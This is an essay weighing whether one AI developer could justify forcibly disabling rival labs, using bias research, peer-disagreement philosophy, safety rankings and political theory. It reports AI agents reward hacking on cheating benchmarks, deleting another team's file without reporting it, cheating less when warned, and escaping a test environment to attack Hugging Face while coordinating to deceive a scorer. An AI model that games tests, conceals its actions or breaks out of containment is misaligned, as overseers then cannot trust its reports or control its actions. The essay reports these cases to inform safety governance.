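People can reach self-serving conclusions without noticing. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments on this in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of material from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned one person in each pair to play the motorcyclist and the other the driver.

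Before bargaining, each participant privately guessed how much a real judge, who had read the same papers, had awarded. An accurate guess earned a small bonus. Each also named the settlement that would seem fair to a neutral third party. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and legal costs mounted as they delayed. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied. Each $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

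On average, the motorcyclists guessed an award $14,527 higher than the drivers did, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. The participants had the same evidence and a reason to be accurate, and their sides were assigned at random.

The researchers then tried to reduce the bias. In one experiment, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the papers. In another, the researchers asked some participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining.

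| Participants | Gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned their side before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| Learned their side after reading | $6,936 | 6% |
| Made no list of weaknesses | $21,783 | 35% |
| Listed weaknesses in their own case | $4,674 | 4% |

Two other remedies failed. Reading an explanation of the bias did not narrow the gap, although it made participants more realistic about what their opponents would predict. Making participants write the most convincing essay they could for the other side widened the gap slightly, if anything, and had no significant effect on how often pairs settled.

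That last result suggests a weakness in the reciprocity test, which also asks people to imagine the other side's position. A's chief executive might argue B's case very well and remain just as sure of her own. The test may do more good if she has to list ways A's case could fail, such as a flaw in its safety tests or a history of false alarms. She could do this in the step that asks her to name a relevant difference between A and B.

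The experiment on timing also supports stating a public criterion before anyone knows who will meet it. Participants who learned their side late had already formed a view of the evidence. If developers agreed on what counted as a dangerous model before testing one, they would have less chance to interpret the evidence in their own favour.

People are also slow to recognize such biases in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked Stanford students to compare themselves with their fellow students on various traits. They then told the students that most people rate themselves too favourably, and asked how accurate their own ratings were. Of those who had rated themselves better than average, 63% said their ratings were accurate, 13% said they had been too modest, and 24% said they had been too generous. A's executive could likewise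 understand self-serving bias, see it in B, and still think she was an exception.

The experiments were short and the participants had little at stake, so we can't infer from the figures how biased a company would be. A company may have lawyers, outside directors and critics who catch its mistakes. But its staff have also chosen their side, been paid to take it, and spent years among people who agree with them.

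### When staying ahead looks altruistic

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, thinks something similar happened there. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he explains why he left after almost two years. He believes that the founders were sincere, that the company selects for altruistic people, and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he worries about where those beliefs lead.

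If Anthropic's staff think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety. Zarkesh says the company at first doubted whether it should do research on making AI more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

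Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because a more charitable view would make its own speed harder to justify on safety grounds. He felt the same pressure, because becoming less cynical about other people made him less comfortable with what he was doing. He says he did not realize how much motivated reasoning he had engaged in until he left.

Jacob Coxon, who left after four months, made a similar complaint. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried that it might have to.

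These are two people's impressions of a large company, and they are better evidence that a pressure exists than of what it caused. Anthropic could have dropped its commitment for reasons unrelated to vanity. Zarkesh also credits it with delaying its next training run and moving many researchers to safety work, which it should have been reluctant to do if staying ahead always came first. Its distrust of OpenAI may also be partly justified. IT之家 reports that Zarkesh accepts that there are historical reasons for it, though he would like Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

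Zarkesh was writing about a race, but the same reasoning applies to unilateral enforcement. If A's staff think the world is safer with A in front, disabling B's machines will look to them like another way to keep it safe. They will also have a reason to dismiss reassuring news about B, because it would weaken their case for acting.

Karpf makes a different criticism of Amodei, saying that his concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". As evidence, Karpf says that Amodei's proposals for pacing AI all benefit Anthropic, that Amodei can revise them when they get in the way, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent, because they would have a conflict of interest if investors in Anthropic paid them well and would soon want jobs at the company if they were paid poorly.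 He thinks bank supervisors avoid this problem because the government requires them to be there.

One decision about fundraising can't reveal much about anybody's motives. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Altman delayed OpenAI's share sale, saying the company should first be able to make confident safety decisions. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. The delay makes Altman look more cautious than Amodei, yet Karpf trusts Altman less.

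### Anthropic's defence

Amodei has answered similar criticism, though not from Zarkesh or Karpf. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's cautious image. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is very close to the belief that worries Zarkesh.

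*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei said much of what Calvin criticized followed from Anthropic's long-standing strategy, because a company can raise standards far more effectively from the frontier. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including the remark about second place, and defended the changes to its safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

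He also gave his own list. In the previous year, he said, Anthropic had helped pass a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, argued for a stronger version of it, and put strict biological safeguards on its models. It had also delayed a model and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

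This is the right sort of reply, because sacrifices are better evidence than assurances. The list is good evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously and will lose money over it. But it is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave if nobody could stop it, since the company made nearly all of these choices while it had to answer to competitors, customers and governments. The California law is the most relevant item, because Anthropic can't repeal a law on its own when it becomes inconvenient.

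### The limits of arguing from motive

Other critics focus more on money. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic cannot afford to let AI stop being an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at a radical pace. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that outside experts thought Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

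Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show that the warnings are false. A plumber who finds a leak will make money by repairing it, but the pipe may still be leaking. The customer has good reason to look under the sink or call a second plumber, but not to assume there is no leak.

When someone benefits from a claim, her word for it counts for less, because she might have said the same thing even if it weren't true. Her motive matters much less when others can check the evidence. If A publishes a test that B's engineers can repeat, A's profits don't change the result. But they might explain why A chose that test and left out others, so a critic should still ask what is missing.

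Arguments from motive also apply to almost everyone in the dispute. B makes money by denying that its model is dangerous. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left but still owned some in OpenAI. Zarkesh, who left, and his former colleagues, who stayed, all have a reason to believe they chose correctly. If a financial or personal interest were enough to refute somebody, we would have to dismiss both sides and would learn nothing about the danger.

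Opposite motives can also explain the same conduct. Basu describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A cynic could read the warning as an advertisement for the product's power, and an admirer could read it as honesty with investors at some disadvantage to the company. Companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither reading has much support. Karpf notices the same problem with Amodei's essays, which seem responsible to readers who already trust him and like salesmanship to those who don't.

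The reciprocity test avoids this guesswork because it works even if everyone is sincere. A critic can grant that A's executive believes her claim and still point out that its fourth part would not persuade her if C said it. This shows that the fourth part needs support from something other than her own confidence, but not that she is lying or even biased.

The test can also miss self-interest. An executive who wanted to ruin B for commercial reasons could find a warrant that passed the test, present good evidence for it, and hide her motive. If the evidence were sound and someone else had checked it, her motive would matter less in judging whether B was dangerous, but it would still matter in deciding whether to give her more power.

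Independent evidence will be easier to find for A's judgment than for its restraint. Outsiders can compare A's past warnings with what happened and examine how its models behave in tests. But they have never seen how A acts when it has overwhelming power over its rivals, and by the time they do, it may be too late to act on what they learn.

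## Can a better safety record defeat the test?

Company A's strongest asymmetry claim is that it is more careful than Company B. Suppose this is true, and A tests its models for longer, reports accidents promptly and has raised fewer false alarms. Outsiders can check all of this, and some of B's engineers would admit it in private. B's chief executive still thinks A is wrong about B's next model, so A has to decide how far its better record allows it to disregard her.

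### What a better record is worth in a disagreement

A good record counts for less here than one might expect. Let *a* be the chance that A judges a model correctly, and *b* the chance that B does. If dangerous and safe models are equally common and the two companies err independently, the chance that A is right when they disagree is

P(A is right) = a(1 − b) / (a(1 − b) + b(1 − a))

If A is right about 90% of models and B about 80%, A is right in only 69% of their disagreements. If Laboratory C is as accurate as B and takes B's side, A's chance of being right drops to 36%. That chance also depends on how common real danger is. If only one suspicious model in ten is dangerous, and A warns of danger while B alone disagrees, A is right 20% of the time.

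A's executive may object that B is biased in favour of its own model. That bias would make A more likely to be right, but A has a commercial interest too, and the formula does not determine which accuracy figures they should use.

### When A may discount B's opinion

Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. Thomas Kelly defines two people as epistemic peers on a question if they know the evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. A's executive denies that B is A's peer, and she needs a reason for doing so.

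In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, David Christensen argues that a person's reason for discounting an opponent's view must be independent of her own reasoning about the disputed question. In one of his examples, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out what each diner owes on a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. The first friend can't use her own answer of $43 as evidence that the second made a mistake. Lougheed explains in *The Epistemology of Agreement and the Independence Thesis* that philosophers who take this view think such an argument begs the question against the opponent.

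Independent reasons are often easy to find. The first friend could discount the second's answer if the second had drunk a bottle of wine or said that each diner owed $450, more than the whole bill. Similarly, A's executive could discount B's opinion if B had skipped its shutdown tests, but not merely because B had called a dangerous model safe.

Christensen also thinks a person should change her mind substantially only if she has good independent reason to think the person who disagrees with her is reliable. If A knows too little about Laboratory C to tell how good C's judgment is, A need not give C's opinion equal weight. But A can't conclude from this that its own judgment is better.

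A's safety staff might respond to the disagreement by redoing their analysis. Brauer points out in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that Christensen's requirement could exclude only the original piece of reasoning or all reasoning of the same type. On the narrower reading, a fresh analysis could carry some weight. It would carry more if different people did it with different methods, since the same team may repeat its mistake.

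Adam Elga explains why A can't treat its disagreement with B as evidence that A is the better judge. In his example, two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch the same race and see different winners. Neither can conclude that she is the better judge just because she thinks the other got this race wrong. If A and B disagreed about ten models, A's executive could count A as right all ten times, and B's executive could do the same for B. Neither count would show who is the better judge, because neither executive has checked the verdicts against what the models went on to do.

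Elga makes an exception for disputes that involve many other disagreements. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about several related moral questions, so neither side regards the other as a peer. A and B may likewise disagree about how fast AI will improve, what a laboratory test can reveal and whether governments will act. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* agrees with Elga, against Christensen, that no one can judge impartially who counts as a peer. This makes it easier for A's executive to keep her own opinion. But B's executive may dismiss A in the same way, so the exception does not help A persuade B's executive.

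Kelly defends A more directly. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance that B's model is dangerous. A says 80% and B says 20%. If both moved to 50%, B's bad reasoning would influence the result as much as A's good reasoning. Kelly at first argued that the person who had reasoned correctly could keep their view. He later gave an opponent's opinion some weight, but held that the original evidence still counts.

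He also thinks Christensen's requirement can be too strict. A historian who set aside all her reasoning about whether the Holocaust happened would lose her best grounds for discounting someone who denies it. *From Independence to Conciliationism* argues that one can accept an independence requirement without concluding that disagreeing peers should move towards each other's views.

This debate is still open, but we can assess A's claim without settling it. If Kelly is right, A's executive may be reasonable to keep her belief, but B's executive will think it reasonable to keep hers. To persuade B, A still needs evidence that doesn't presuppose A's verdict on the model, such as an arithmetical error in B's safety report.

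### Four conditions for appealing to a record

A's appeal to its record does not beg the question if it meets these conditions:

1. The criterion is public, and its authors fixed it before anyone knew the scores.
2. Someone other than A measures how well each developer meets it.
3. B accepts that it is relevant.
4. A would yield the warrant to B if B scored higher.

Setting the criterion early and using an outside examiner keep A's opinion of B's model out of the comparison. B's acceptance means A is arguing from something B already grants. A's willingness to yield, which Hare's role reversal also requires, shows that the record is A's real reason. But each condition has exceptions.

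Fixing the criterion early does little good if A already knows who will win. For example, a company with a large publications department could propose, years in advance, that the developer with the most published safety reports should police the others. A criterion introduced late can still be fair. If a leaked memo showed that B's managers had hidden a failed shutdown test, A could cite it even though nobody had listed hiding results as a criterion. B would condemn that conduct in anyone else, so it couldn't complain that A had invented the standard to suit itself.

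An outside examiner may still depend on one of the companies. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce accepts no money that gives a funder editorial control, but an OpenAI executive might still want a second examiner before accepting a ranking that put Anthropic first.

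Outside examiners raise difficulties besides money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that a new independence standard for evaluators ignores pending job offers and cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a harsh report. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A can sometimes do without an outside examiner by publishing a test that B's engineers can repeat.

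Requiring B to accept the criterion could give B a veto. A company that never tests its models will probably deny that testing matters. A could reasonably override this objection if B used the same measure in its own advertisements or demanded it from suppliers. A also needs B to accept the criterion for the purpose A has in mind. B might agree that a low rate of cheating is a good reason for a bank to buy A's agent, but not that it is a reason for A to decide which laboratories may operate.

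While A is far ahead, it gives up nothing by promising to yield. If B then overtakes it, A may start claiming that the test is flawed. The promise also has to cover Laboratory C. If C scored highest, A's executive would have to accept that a laboratory run by a foreign state could shut her company down. If she would refuse, her company's safety record was not her only reason, and she has to state the others.

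### What current rankings show

Several organizations now compare AI developers, though none designed its comparison to choose an enforcer. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

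The score is an average over 25 scenarios. In one, described by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's best score lies just above that range, so Anthropic's lead over Google is much less certain than either company's lead over xAI's Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of runs.

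Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's on a different cheating test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they could attack and which methods they could use. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that in 475 runs per model, three OpenAI models tried to cheat 11.4% to 14.1% of the time, and two Anthropic models 7.8% and 9.1% of the time. These models were older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's list, and the tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But the critic who wrote in November that Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's could cite the British test, and an OpenAI employee could cite Gray Swan's.

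The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. For the July edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, including their safety policies, governance and openness. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment.

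| Measure | Subject | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, cheating | Agents doing ordinary tasks | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | Resistance to hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads | Google |
| AISI, cheating | Agents doing hacking exercises | Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | Company policy and practice | Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute, risk assessment | How well companies look for dangers | OpenAI |

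Which company leads therefore depends on the criterion. Some differences are small, such as Google's narrow lead over Claude models on prompt injection. A company that chose its criterion after seeing these results could still make a respectable case for any of the three as the safest developer. A combined score would not settle the question, because someone would have to decide how much each measure counts. The Future of Life Institute let each expert choose the weights.

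The rankings agree more about which developers belong at the bottom than about which belong at the top. xAI's Grok 4.7 came second to last on Gray Swan's cheating test, and the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade. A record can therefore be a good reason to worry about a particular developer even if it does not identify the best one. Positions also change quickly. Between the winter and summer editions of the institute's index, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

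Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and no company scored above a D+ in existential safety, the area closest to A's argument. If A's warrant lets the safest developer stop the others, it would authorize the best of a poorly graded group, even if that company is not safe enough. If the warrant requires that developer to be safe, these grades suggest that no company qualifies yet.

The examiners are also open to dispute. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Neither fact shows that the results are biased, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model. However, it keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them, which also makes the test harder for a rival to check.

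### Is the company as safe as its model?

A low cheating rate is some evidence of careful work by the company that trained the model. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI found no clear connection between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training techniques have a substantial effect. The company chooses those techniques, so it deserves part of the credit or blame for the rate.

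But models from the same company vary too much for one score to describe the company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, more than three times Claude Opus 5.5's score. It is more plausible that the test mostly measures how one model turned out than that these companies' characters changed dramatically between releases.

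A company's latest safety score can also differ from its earlier record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. By December, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI's supporters could say that the company had learned from the incident, while its critics could say that a record should include the whole year.

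Even if a model behaves perfectly, we learn little from that about what its owner would do with it. An agent that never cheats does the task it is given, so if A's executives ordered it to disable B's data centre, its reliability would make the attack more likely to succeed. Conversely, a company with a badly behaved model may act responsibly by keeping it in the laboratory.

The Future of Life Institute's index is more useful here because it examines how companies govern themselves. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group, and said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Outsiders would need to know who can restrain A's leaders before trusting A with power over its rivals. But the index can assess only how those arrangements work today.

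### From good conduct to unchecked power

All these records come from companies that face competitors, customers and courts. If A forcibly shut down every other project, it could escape much of that pressure. A's good conduct so far could have come from good character, fear of the consequences, or both. A would behave much the same now whichever is true, but once it had nothing to fear, its behaviour would depend heavily on which it was.

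A longer record does not solve this problem. A cashier who has never stolen under a security camera may be honest or may be deterred by the camera. If she has already worked under it for ten years, another year will not show which. Her employer would learn more from one afternoon when she thought the camera was broken.

An experiment in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much conditions can affect the behaviour of AI agents. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, the strictest of which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with no instruction against it and 8.5% of the time under the strictest set, though four models cheated more after a warning. Anyone who had seen only the strict results would have guessed that the models cheated about a quarter as often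 as they did without a warning. The figures don't carry over to companies, but generalizing from a company's supervised behaviour would be the same mistake.

The nearest evidence about companies is how they have treated their own promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. A critic could conclude that A would also revise a promise to use its power sparingly.

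A can reasonably reply that if competition made the companies weaken their pledges, a company without competitors would find its promises easier to keep. But competition also discourages some bad behaviour, because customers and staff can leave for a rival. Without rivals, A would lose that check along with the pressure to cut corners. Its record can't show which loss would matter more, because A has always had competitors.

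A's executive can fairly say that a better safety record is still evidence, even if it is weak, because past conduct predicts future conduct to some extent. Parents check a babysitter's references even though they won't be there to watch. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a similar view about AI in its headline. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. If small misdeeds predict larger ones, a developer with few of them is somewhat more likely to behave well.

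She can add that someone has to decide. If an emergency forced a choice between A, B and C, and no other body could act, it would be foolish to choose at random when one had a better record. The independence requirement allows a choice based on records, because an outsider can compare them without taking A's side about B's model.

This reply supports choosing A only if there are no options beyond the three listed. As with the three-step argument for forcible shutdown, A's executive still has to show that no court, regulator or group of developers could decide instead.

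The amount of evidence needed also depends on whether anyone can undo the choice. An employer may hire a promising candidate on two good references because she can dismiss him if he does badly, but the same references would be a poor reason to give him the job for life. Similarly, a modestly better record might be enough to prefer A if others could take the power back after a week. But if A would begin by disabling everyone able to take it back, we would have to use the same record to predict how A would act when nobody could do so, which nobody has ever observed.

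## Do better values, or a democratic home country, defeat the test?

We can suppose that Laboratory C's home government jails its critics and has never let an election remove it from power. Company A's chief executive would object to C shutting her company down even if C came first in every safety ranking. Her objection is partly political, because she thinks powerful AI belongs with people who have good values, or at least live in a democracy.

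Better values and a democratic home country are separate reasons, and swapping the developers affects them differently. If the justification is that a developer with good values may stop developers with bad ones, C's directors will think they qualify. They value public order, prosperity and their country's independence, and they see A as a greedy company from a country that pushes others around. Appealing to good values therefore settles the dispute no better than appealing to "the true church" did. But C's directors can't claim that voters in their country can dismiss the government. If A's executive relies on that fact, she is citing a difference they can recognize, even if they don't care about it.

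### The danger of permanent dictatorship

She can use this difference under the reciprocity test. A critic of A can accept that C's state is much worse than A's, just as Waldron denied any moral equivalence between governments and their enemies.

Dictators have always needed people to do the spying, arresting and shooting, and those people can refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, their forces never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that this dependence on human enforcers has limited authoritarian rule throughout history, and that powerful AI may end that dependence. Amodei's June essay on AI policy warns that the resulting repression could be permanent.

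Other countries might be unable to help. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that can find and combine software flaws by itself.

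On this view, the most important difference between A and C is that a mistake in A's favour would be much easier to correct. Voters in A's country could replace a government that misused decisive AI, whereas people in C's state might never get another chance to replace theirs. Treating A and C alike because both are sincere would ignore this difference.

This is a powerful reason to prefer A to C. Whether it is a reason for A to attack depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose that decisive AI would lead to permanent oppression 60% of the time in C's hands and 10% of the time in A's. Let *c* be the chance that C gains decisive control if A holds back, and assume that otherwise nobody does. If A's attack is certain to give A decisive control, it lowers the risk of permanent oppression only when

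0.10 < 0.60 × *c*

or when *c* is above about 17%. If *c* is 10%, the risk is 6% without the attack and 10% with it, even though A is six times safer than C. The calculation is generous to A, since it leaves out the chance that the attack fails or starts a war.

Judging by figures Anthropic cites, governments could keep C's chances down by ordinary means. One analysis projects that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce only 4% as much AI computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that tighter export controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. But Anthropic also puts the best American models only "several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, so A's executive could reasonably think that *c* is high if governments do nothing.

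### Leading is different from enforcing

Anthropic says democracies "must lead" in AI, but it doesn't claim that one company may stop the others. It asks policymakers to close gaps in chip export controls, promote American AI abroad, and deter what it calls distillation attacks, in which a developer uses fraudulent accounts to collect another company's model outputs to train its own model. It hopes these measures would give democracies a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. It wants elected governments to be responsible for the rules, and it supports safety talks with Chinese experts.

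Amodei's plan also depends on governments. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

C's directors would still rightly see this as an attempt to hold them back. But a country that refuses to sell chips is withholding something of its own, whereas a company that wrecks C's data centre is destroying C's property. Most states claim the right to refuse a sale and recognize that others have it too. A's executive can therefore use these arguments to support export controls, but she needs another argument for the break-in.

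### What Chinese officials say

Laboratory C is imaginary and could belong to any foreign state. China is the obvious real comparison, because Anthropic describes it as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented frontier laboratories.

Chinese officials talk more about who gets a say than about who should win. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which a conference in Shanghai adopted as a call to all countries, emphasizes national sovereignty, help for developing countries, and the United Nations as the main channel for cooperation. The language was sharper a year later, when President Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, told the same annual conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting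 one country's security above that of others.

Five days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which rejected "digital intelligent hegemony", cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and rules that one country imposes on the rest. Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI, also warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolize AI resources in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026).

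| Question | Anthropic and Amodei | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Who should lead in AI? | Democracies | No single country |
| Who should make international rules? | A coalition of democracies that others can join | All countries, mainly through the UN |
| May a country restrict exports for its own security? | Yes, and the US should do more | They object to foreign restrictions but propose their own |
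| Does a country's political system matter? | Yes, a great deal | Each country should choose its own path |
| Should companies be in charge? | No, they need checks | No, governments should lead |

The positions are most alike on exports. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that in October, three months after Xi's speech, two Chinese ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict exports of models with two trillion parameters or more. The commerce ministry cited national security and the need to keep AI under human control, reasons close to those American officials and companies give.

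Each side also wants to lead while accusing the other of seeking dominance. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that China warns of "hegemonic" threats in the plan, but also aims to build global supply chains under its control and to lead in strategic technologies. The service works for the US Congress, which may influence what it emphasizes.

The main difference is that the Chinese documents ask for non-interference, which any country could demand on the same terms, rather than arguing that one-party states would be better guardians of AI. That makes their principle more reciprocal than the claim that democracies must lead. But non-interference protects governments from one another and does nothing for people threatened by their own government. Anthropic's argument addresses their situation directly.

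Some of the disagreement is about facts. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale illicit distillation. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that in April a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called American claims about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless". Account records could help settle a dispute like that, but they can't show whether sovereignty matters more than the right to vote out a government.

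Each country's public statements help show what it has already conceded, whatever it would do with a decisive lead. If C were a Chinese company, its directors would struggle to reconcile an attack on A with their government's opposition to unilateral rules and the use of force. The same principles would count against the mutual sabotage between states that some American strategists expect.

### Do liberal states have special permissions?

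Some philosophers think a state's political system affects when it may use force. In *The Morality of Targeted Killing* (2011), the legal scholar Fernando Tesón examines when liberal governments, such as the United States government, may deliberately kill a named person. In *Targeted Killings Symposium*, Altman (2012) summarizes the conditions for killing a terrorist in a peaceful city such as Paris. The killing must be necessary to save a substantial number of innocent people, the government must have a just cause, the terrorist must be culpable, and capture must be impossible or prohibitively burdensome.

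Tesón (2012), in *Targeted Killings Symposium*, defines a terrorist as someone who kills innocent people *and* pursues an unjust cause, and concludes that a liberal government always has a just cause against terrorists. This definition is legitimate, but it won't persuade anyone who disputes whose cause is just. A could define a rogue laboratory as one that builds dangerous AI for an unjust regime. A would then always have a just cause against rogue laboratories, but C's directors would deny that their laboratory was rogue.

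Tesón's other conditions make his view much less convenient for A. He denies that a state can gain the right to kill terrorists on sight by declaring war on them, because the state could then remove the limits on its own power. Governments also make mistakes about whom to target and whether a killing is necessary, so he would make targeted killing illegal in principle. The country's highest authority could waive the ban, but would have to explain its reasons to the citizens. Altman thinks that sincere explanations would restrain governments but that hardly any government would give them, and Tesón admits that his proposal is an ideal.

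Destroying computers is far less serious than killing, so A might only have to meet weaker conditions. But even Tesón, who thinks liberal governments always have a just cause against terrorists, requires them to answer to their citizens when they make an exception to the law. A has no citizens to answer to, and its executive can't waive the law.

She might appeal to another part of Tesón's view, which allows more killing in a "wartime setting" such as Afghanistan, where the ordinary tools of crime control could not work. Police from A's country can't enter Laboratory C either. Altman replied to Tesón that states that don't yet cooperate enough to police terrorism across borders should cooperate more, and need not fall back on the rules of war. That answer helps less if a catastrophe is only weeks away. In any case, the wartime argument couldn't justify attacking Company B if B is in a country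 with working police and courts.

The American philosopher John Rawls set stricter limits on what liberal states may do to others. His 1999 book *The Law of Peoples* describes Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that is not liberal because only Muslims may hold its highest offices. But it tolerates other religions, respects basic human rights, consults the groups that make up its society, and has no aggressive aims against its neighbours. Rawls calls such a society decent. He argues that liberal societies should treat it as an equal and not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make it liberal.

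Rawls thought that respect would encourage a decent society to reform itself, while contempt would make it bitter. Critics reply that this is unfair to a citizen of Kazanistan who wants the same political rights as her Muslim neighbours. Rawls lets representatives of whole societies agree on the rules without consulting individual citizens like her.

He is much less tolerant of what he calls outlaw states, which are aggressive or violate human rights. Other societies may fight them in self-defence and, in grave cases, intervene to protect the people living in them. He uses the term "benevolent absolutisms" for states that respect human rights but give their people no meaningful part in political decisions, and says that these states may defend themselves against attack.

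By Rawls's standards, if C's state is decent or a benevolent absolutism, its lack of free elections would not justify an attack. A's executive would have to show that C's state threatened other countries or seriously abused its own people. Anthropic makes such accusations against the Chinese government, including repression of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang and hacking of foreign companies and governments.

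A's executive could object that Rawls wrote about threats that give some warning. If C's state would become dangerous only after it had decisive AI, A's country might have to act before any aggression occurred. That is a serious gap in applying Rawls to AI. But C could say the same about A's country, and a rule that allowed attacking a state for what it might do later would permit many wars. Rawls also gives the right of self-defence to societies, and nothing in his argument extends it to companies.

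### Correct values and accountable values

Suppose A's values really are better than C's. C's directors disagree, and A cannot settle the matter by repeating that they are wrong. But A may be able to show that it is accountable for living up to its values, meaning that other people can find out whether it does and stop it if it doesn't.
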